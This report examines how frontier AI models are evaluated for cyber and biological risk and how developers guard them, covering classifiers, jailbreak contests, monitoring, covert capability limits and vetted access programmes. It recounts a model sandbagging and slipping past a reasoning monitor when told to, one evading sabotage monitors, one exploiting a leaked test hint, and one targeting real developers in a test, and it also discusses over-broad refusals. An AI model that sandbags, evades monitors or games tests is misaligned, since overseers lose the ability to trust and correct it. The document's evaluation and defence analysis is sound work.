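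The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices complete the whole process. But so few people succeeded in either group that it couldn't rule out a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could plausibly have done anything from cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to multiplying them by about 2.6.

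The models may have helped with growing cells. Among participants who stayed for the full study, 51 of 64 with a model succeeded at that step, compared with 40 of 64 without one. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance when the researchers include everyone who took part. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't establish what a novice could do with Astra.

Researchers can run trials more cheaply without a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 biology novices at computers, using tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, took the written tests. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training, did longer tasks that required programming. A study like this can show whether a model gives people knowledge they lack, but not whether they could keep a cell culture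 alive. A large gain on computer tasks might therefore lead to only a small gain in laboratory work.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. Testers may give the model better tools, more attempts or more time to work, or retrain it for the task. Two teams can test the same model and get very different results because one put more work into elicitation.

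How evaluators score refusals can determine whether a model passes a threshold. OpenAI has a set of 60 questions about the practical know-how involved in making biological weapons, with an indicative threshold of 80 per cent. Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, Astra's score rose to 90 per cent.

Counting every refusal as a success gives a cautious upper limit on the model's ability, but probably overstates it. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its scores, which can also mislead if those questions are harder or easier than the rest.

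A better solution is to test a "helpful-only" version, which almost never refuses, with the separate filters switched off. Testers need to know what the model could do if a user or a thief got past its protections. A helpful-only version is still an imperfect guide, because the extra training can change other abilities. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra's ordinary version scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher figure.

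Test results also depend on how much work testers let a model do. For its time horizons, UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This limit keeps results comparable over the years, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, but it thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that, and a well-funded attacker would have no reason to stop there.

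### Why failure proves less than success

If a model writes a working exploit, testers can run it to confirm that the model has the ability. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because it may have refused, run out of tokens, lacked a useful tool or been unlucky on that attempt.

Testers can miss a serious capability by chance if they make too few attempts. A model that succeeds at an attack one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so a tester who stopped there could easily conclude that the model was incapable of the attack. An attacker who made 50 attempts would have a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success, at a total cost of $2,500 if each attempt cost $50.

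Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, however, watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", and Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet. Still, someone who had seen only Irregular's results might have concluded that Astra could not break into such targets.

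A model could also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbags by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. Models also often recognise that they are being tested, which weakens tests of how they choose to behave more than tests of what they can do.

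Passing results can also be wrong, as Astra's memory of old browser flaws shows. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, early versions of the model worked out that each question had only one right answer because the testers had left the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting. Testers can usually check a suspicious success by reading how the model reached its answer or trying a new problem, but failures are harder to check because testers can't try every prompt and tool that an attacker might.

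### Government testers

Outside testers can catch mistakes that a developer overlooks or would prefer not to find. CAISI, the main US government tester, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it signed three more in May 2026, so five developers now give it access to models before release. By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes give the center versions with reduced safeguards so that its staff can look for national security risks.

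The number of assessments is weak evidence of how thorough they were or whether any of them changed a release. The agreements are voluntary, and the center has no permanent legal standing. Its previous director left after four days, when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. SecureWorld argues that the center's credibility will depend on whether its findings affect what companies release and how.

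Classified testing lets governments use information that they can't share with a company. A tester with security clearance can check a model's answers about weapons against secret research, or test the model on unpublished software flaws. Secret questions are also unlikely to end up in a model's training data. But outside scientists can't check the test for mistakes.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA helps set the standard for the classified cyber benchmark created under the June executive order and also decides which models meet it, with no outside check on either. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from the developers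 they would assess. However, they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government.

### How much access outsiders need

Outside testers often get less time and information than they want. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The European Union's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. UK AISI also ran short of time when testing how easily people could monitor Astra, and could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

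Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, testers can send requests and read the answers but can't see inside the model. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to retrain it on the testers' own data. White-box access provides a full view and more control over the retraining. The researchers define three access levels by combining these depths with the information and time testers get.

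| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, written reasoning and the option to switch off filters | Main topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and a description of its safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including retraining and the probabilities behind each answer | Everything in AL1, plus tool settings and details of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
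| AL3 | White-box, including full access to the classifiers | Everything in AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

Deeper access mainly reduces the risk that testers miss a dangerous capability. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester might send thousands of requests without seeing it, while a tester who can read the model's probabilities might detect the risk from far fewer. Retraining the model can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach, and it shows what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

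Developers have reasons to be wary of giving outside testers access to their models. Outsiders could leak trade secrets or use a model's probabilities to work out details of its design. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only version in a real cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Long evaluations also take up staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change in the meantime, so that customers get a different version from the one tested.

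Charnock and colleagues reply that most of these risks are familiar from other industries. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers and let testers work through a controlled connection. They can issue temporary accounts, record everything testers do and show the most sensitive documents only in a secure room. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would save staff time. The researchers consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers now. They are more cautious about AL3 because they know of no outside evaluators who have had white-box access to a closed model.

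Their answer is convincing for trade secrets, but less so for accidents during testing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a UK AISI evaluation in which the model targeted real software developers, one of whom rejected a malicious code change. The institute found no resulting harm and said it would add real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests. Confidentiality agreements can't prevent such an incident, so outside testers who receive powerful models with few safeguards need to contain them as carefully as the models' developers do.

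### Models used only inside companies

Companies usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino note that existing government agreements cover testing before "deployment", and so appear to apply only to models that a company intends to release. They propose that CAISSI negotiate agreements to test internal models as well.

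There is a strong case for testing models before release, since misuse by employees, theft and unauthorised actions can all happen before then. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December were also found through work with unreleased models.

Developers would probably raise the same security objections with more force, since an unreleased model may be a company's most valuable secret. Deciding when to test is also harder, because an internal model can keep improving for months without a planned release to give the government a deadline. UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed substantially when the institute received a newer version, so a single test could soon be out of date. An agreement might instead require a first test before staff throughout the company start using the model, and another after each large gain in ability.

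Such testing would add to the work of a center that Rosen and Covino believe already lacks the legal authority and resources it needs. They recommend that Congress establish the center in law and give it at least $84 million a year.

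## Refusals, classifiers and usage monitoring

A developer can offer the public a model with security-relevant capabilities if it can keep the dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. No single protection does this reliably, so developers combine several, an approach called defence in depth. Some protections change the model, some check each conversation as it happens, and some look for suspicious patterns over weeks of use.

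### From training data to bans

Before training a model, developers can use keyword filters or automated classifiers to remove documents on topics such as weapons production from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes the limits of this approach. Deleting everything an attacker might want would also make the model less helpful to vaccine researchers and security staff. A model can also combine harmless facts into a dangerous answer that appeared nowhere in its training data, and a user can paste the missing knowledge into a conversation. Some researchers instead try to remove a specific ability after training, a method called unlearning, but modest retraining may restore the ability.

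Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge that remains after data deletion. Developers show the model examples of good refusals or reward it for answers that human or AI judges prefer. Unlike deleting data, this training lets the model take context into account, so it can explain a toxin to a student and still refuse someone who has announced a plan to use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what had been assembled through the earlier ones. In a separate test of single harmful requests, it avoided helping about 97 per cent of the time with no outside filter.

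Refusal training changes how a model responds without removing what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that retraining on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Users can also try jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A classifier assesses the conversation separately, so it can block a harmful answer even when a jailbreak has worked on the model.

Once a classifier flags a request, the developer can block it or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, with the same weights and more safeguards. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. When a flagged request comes from software that programmers have connected to Fable 5, Anthropic blocks it by default and gives a reason. Rerouting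 doesn't catch requests that the classifier missed, but it makes false alarms less disruptive, so the developer can set the classifier to flag more requests. If Opus 4.8 can answer a dangerous question and doesn't refuse, the user still gets an answer.

An attacker can divide a project among many conversations so that no single one looks alarming. To find such attacks, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Every customer loses some privacy so that Anthropic can find a few attackers, even though the company promises not to train new models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it.

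When reviewers identify a malicious user, the developer can close the account, as Anthropic did with the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. A ban stops future misuse that other protections might miss, but a well-funded group can open new accounts. As a milder step, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so someone flagged by mistake loses some answers but keeps the account.

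OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including during long tasks. Its staff retest the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and attack it with automated systems. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't give jailbreak success rates, which makes it hard to compare Astra's protections with Fable 5's. OpenAI also monitors all outside use of Astra with tools, in case the model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. This monitoring may be weaker than it looks, because Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. Astra also hid most of its deliberate errors in the sandbagging test.

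### How a constitutional classifier works

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what a model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. Language models use the rules to write many examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and developers train the classifier to tell them apart. Developers can therefore train the classifier without waiting for real people to ask for weapons. If a rule proves too broad, they can rewrite it, generate new examples and retrain.

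The classifier gives each conversation a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower cut-off stops more attacks but also more harmless conversations.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests from 86 to 4.4 per cent. However, one participant in a public contest found a universal jailbreak, which works on most forbidden requests in a subject. Its main weakness was that the second classifier checked answers without the requests, and some harmful answers look innocent on their own.

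Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a replacement that works in two stages. The first is a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

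p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one mid-sized open-weight model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

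Each training conversation has a single label, even though harmful conversations often begin harmlessly. A probe trained equally on every word would learn to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the passages that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. They also average its score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

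If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier reads the question and answer together. The final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the larger classifier at 45 per cent. The researchers ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic for refusal.

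| | First version, 2025 | Newer version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Attack tests | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious breach in about 198,000 attempts |

The newer system clearly uses far less computing power, but the other two comparisons are harder to interpret. Anthropic found that the first version's increase in refusals was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own implementation of the older design, it refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, and the newer system refused about a third less than that. Anthropic's announcement gives a fall of 87 per cent because it uses the original 0.38 figure as the baseline.

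The two attack tests also measured different things. The newer one counted a serious breach only when a single attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By that standard, testers found 13 breaches in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, they would have found three or four in their test of the newer system. They found only one, which is encouraging, but luck could explain part of the difference.

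Nobody in that test found a universal jailbreak against the newer system. However, paid testing of an earlier two-stage design had found none either, and experts outside the programme then broke that design with substantial effort and automated tools. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier may also produce a worse answer than the unprotected model would have given. On a set of difficult science questions, two attack techniques cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent.

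Classifier rules are especially hard to write for nuclear weapons, because governments keep secret much of the knowledge that would help to recognise a dangerous question. In 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Anthropic built it using warning signs, supplied by the agency, that separate weapons work from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. In preliminary tests the classifier sorted worrying from harmless conversations with 96 per cent accuracy. But the share of flagged users who are dangerous depends largely on how rare dangerous users are, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure.

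### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 10 of them are malicious. Its first check detects 95 per cent of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. A second, independent check examines everything the first flagged. It also detects 95 per cent of malicious conversations, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones.

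| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged by the first check | 9.5 | About 10,000 |
| Flagged by both checks | About 9 | About 100 |

The first check is very accurate by ordinary standards, yet only about one in a thousand of the conversations it flags is malicious. If the company closed accounts based on this check alone, it would ban about a thousand innocent people for each attacker. After the second check, about one in 12 flagged conversations is malicious, and a small team could read all 109 of them in a day. However, adding the second check means the service misses about one malicious conversation a day instead of one every two days.

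The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check made the same mistakes as the first, it would clear few of the 10,000 harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and their larger classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. That helps explain why the combination worked better, but it doesn't make the two checks fully independent.

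### Testing the protections

Attackers will adapt to the safeguards they encounter, so a classifier's error rates aren't enough to show that a model is safe to release. In 2025 UK AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Under these principles, a developer should state what its safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify its conclusion that the safeguards, evidence and plan are sufficient.

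Anthropic stated its aim for Fable 5's cyber classifiers in fairly concrete terms. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and accepted that nobody could make them perfect. The evidence at launch came from several groups:

- In a public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts on an older model with similar protections. They found no universal jailbreak and succeeded on two individual tasks.
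- In a private contest on Fable 5 itself, participants made 2,000 submissions and none succeeded.
- Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5 per cent of a set of simple cyber tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards.
- One outside partner tried harmful single requests with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.
- UK AISI got answers to individual harmful questions within hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but it couldn't reliably complete long ones.

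These results support Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5's protections were very hard to break, but the model was easier to defend in the contests than it would be in the real world, because participants couldn't automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. UK AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and stressed that its results were interim.

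Export restrictions took Fable 5 offline three days after its release, after a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws. If so, bypassing the safeguards gave the researchers no new ability to attack. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

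The dispute showed that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with several partners, including Amazon. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0 regardless of the other factors. One that helped a model discover the Log4Shell flaw would have scored highly in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score 0 now that every scanner detects it. Judges may raise the final score but not lower it. Scoring still requires an accurate account of what other tools can do, and a developer that wants its product back on the market has an incentive to conclude that they can do a lot.

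#### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use similar arguments. If a safeguard evaluation finds that experts need a week to break a model's protections, the safety case must include an argument that a week is long enough to keep the risk acceptable.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse acceptably low. The developer first hires people to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. It then calculates how far that effort would reduce the risk, using a model of how many people might attempt serious harm, how long they would persist and how much the AI would help them. After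 release, the developer updates the estimate as attackers find new techniques, and responds if the risk rises above an acceptable level.

Account bans and fast repairs matter even when attackers can eventually beat every classifier. If an attacker needs two weeks to find a jailbreak and loses the account after one week, many attempts will fail. But if someone posts a working jailbreak online, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

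The weakest part of such a safety case is the estimate of how many attackers exist and how determined they are, because catastrophic attacks are too rare to provide much data. A developer could conclude that the risk is low by assuming that few people would try, but a written safety case at least lets a regulator or an outside expert challenge that assumption. The Frontier Model Forum says developers have only begun to explore this kind of documentation.

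### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests it believed were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who finds a small gap is likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also sorted cyber requests into four categories.

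| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test security, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
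| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying logs after an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Professional security testers do the work in the second category every day, so for them the classifier was close to a blanket ban on Fable 5, even when it worked as intended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports criticism that the model rerouted every cybersecurity question. Anthropic's published categories are narrower, though Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. The same article argues that the United States should give advanced tools to as many defenders as possible while it is still ahead, even if some attackers also get them. That argument is strongest for finding and fixing flaws, and much weaker for ransomware, which has little defensive use.

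Anthropic reported that Fable 5 switched to the older model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with false alarms. But an average over all users is a poor guide to how often specialists are affected. A virologist might be switched to the older model in almost every session, even if someone who uses Fable 5 to draft contracts never is.

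The restrictions on biology were broader still. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. People who asked about their symptoms or laboratory results got the weaker model. In August, after several weeks of work, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. This cut biology reroutes by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

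The size of that improvement suggests that most of the original reroutes did little to protect anyone. Anthropic argues that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Accepting excess reroutes in exchange for an earlier release is reasonable if the restrictions are temporary and users know about them. A better classifier may never be enough for professional biologists, because their legitimate questions can be identical to dangerous ones, and they will need some form of vetted access. Anthropic again paired a restricted public model with a less restricted one in its next release, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

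### When a safeguard may be secret

At launch, Anthropic also made Fable 5's answers less useful, without telling users, when they asked for help building frontier AI models, such as designing the systems that train them. When it suspected distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers, it openly rerouted the request. Some accounts describe the hidden restriction too narrowly, as aimed at people trying to copy Anthropic's technology.

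Anthropic disclosed the covert limits, but in one paragraph of a 319-page document. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the original wording. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and said that it would reroute these requests openly too.

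*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard to learn where its limits lie. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. This explanation has some support, because when Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

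Hiding the restriction damaged trust more than the restriction itself. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible cyber and biology filters, though they were frustrating, but said the hidden limits did the damage. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, complain or use another product, whereas one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may act on it and has no reason to report a false alarm. The developer then loses one of the main ways to learn that its classifier is wrong.

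The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that allies won't adopt a model that its developer can silently weaken. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this restriction. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that the company was still using its best model for frontier research while limiting what others could do with it. Users couldn't tell whether a hidden limit protected the public or the company's lead.

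Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. If Anthropic published the exact score at which its classifier blocks a request, or the examples it used for training, attackers could build a copy and practise against it. The general design is less sensitive, and Cunningham and colleagues published theirs, including the weight each stage gets. A developer may also need to monitor a suspicious account quietly for a few days to find others connected to it, because an immediate ban would warn the whole group. Neither secrecy about these details nor quiet monitoring requires the developer to mislead users about the answers they receive.

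The hardest case is a suspected attacker who could learn from each visible block how to avoid the next one. A deliberately faulty answer might waste that person's time. But the developer rarely knows that a suspect is really an attacker, and in the illustration above, relying on a single very accurate check would send faulty answers to about a thousand innocent users for each attacker. Even after human review, a plain refusal or a ban would usually protect the public just as well without deceiving anyone.

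Developers should therefore disclose which subjects they restrict and notify users whenever a safeguard blocks, reroutes or weakens an answer. They can withhold the details of detection from users but share them with outside testers, who can check that the safeguard covers only the disclosed subjects.

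## Restricting full capability to vetted users

Professional security testers and virologists often need help that the classifiers on public models block. Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it refuses to others. These users often get a model that is more permissive but no more capable. For example, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure in May 2026. It had trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to outperform the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

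In a staged release, everyone eventually gets the same model, but some people get it first. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai let only selected security partners use its GLM-5.3 model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, GLM-5.3 was an open-weight model. With Anthropic's Mythos models, by contrast, vetted partners have kept permissions that users of the public Fable versions don't get.

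Trusted access requires more than an identity check, which a criminal with a valid passport can pass. The check mainly ensures that there is someone to hold responsible. A developer also needs to know whether the applicant has a legitimate use for the capability, has permission to test the systems involved, and can keep intruders out of the account.

### The idea of structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the reasoning behind these schemes before any model could hack well. A trained model is both a file of information and a tool. A developer that publishes the file gives away both, but one that keeps it on its own servers can let others use the tool under conditions, such as limits on which capabilities they can access.

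Shevlane argued that developers couldn't get the same control by publishing only part of a system. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by releasing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for the missing code could use the full model, and the rest couldn't run it at all.

Structured access needs use controls, which govern who may use a model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or copying the model to escape those limits. Vetting is a use control, and it stops working if someone steals the weights. GPT-3 was an early example of structured access, because people needed OpenAI's approval to use it or build products on it.

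Structured access includes any controlled interface, even a public chatbot with filters. Trusted access is the narrower case in which the controls vary with the user. Differential access is the policy goal of giving defenders better or earlier capabilities than attackers. Trusted access is one way to pursue that goal, and subsidising small organisations' use of the tools is another.

### Project Glasswing

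Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Access was by invitation only, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the AI vendor WaveSpeed.

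Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

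Partners at first got a model that the public couldn't use at all. They were due to move to Mythos 5 from June. Anthropic retains all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, so vetted users give up some privacy. A partner can also lose access without doing anything wrong, as happened under the US export order in June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, access returned for a set of US organisations after the government approved it.

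Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals outside Glasswing. The program removes certain safeguards from the company's models for their legitimate work, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to write a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access for Cyber switched on, the same model writes the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. If the user then asks to run the attack against a live website, that version refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool.

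The request in OpenAI's example names a website but includes no evidence that the user has permission to attack it. At the most permissive level, OpenAI therefore relies heavily on vetting users beforehand. At the middle level, safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third-party systems. Since June 2026, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant login methods.

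The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, which has two levels of trusted access called Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue, but normally only businesses and other organisations can get Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, security experience, planned work and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract isn't enough to get approved.

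| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

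Approved customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell access or build it into a product for their own customers. The extra permissions are off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved internet addresses. OpenAI's usual data retention still applies to approved customers. The Daybreak help page forbids unauthorised attacks, but doesn't explain which breaches would end a customer's access or how to appeal.

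When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it didn't name the testers who would first get the model's advanced cyber capabilities or explain how it had chosen them. Astra's monitors can halt work they classify as unauthorised. OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

OpenAI said at the time that wider defensive access would follow through Blue, and in May it had expected access to broaden as its checks improved. Under the terms in force in late November, Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also has Red, and using GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. So far, the rules have limited OpenAI's strongest models to people who work for approved organisations.

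### Vetting biologists

According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the biology filters that Anthropic kept on Fable 5 after August made the model unsuitable for professional research or drug development. Anthropic planned to address this by giving vetted researchers access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program is the biological counterpart of the Cyber Verification Program. The 30-day retention of Mythos-class traffic also applies to biologists, and the June shutdown affected them too.

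Purpose is harder to verify in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show a contract that names the network to be tested. A virologist can show proof of employment and perhaps a safety committee's approval, but a question about how a mutation affects a virus could help someone develop either a vaccine or a weapon. However, biology has a later checkpoint, unlike a working software exploit, which needs no laboratory. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen what customers request, as Shevlane noted, so a dishonest researcher might get an answer from the model and still fail to get the material.

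### What Glasswing partners found and fixed

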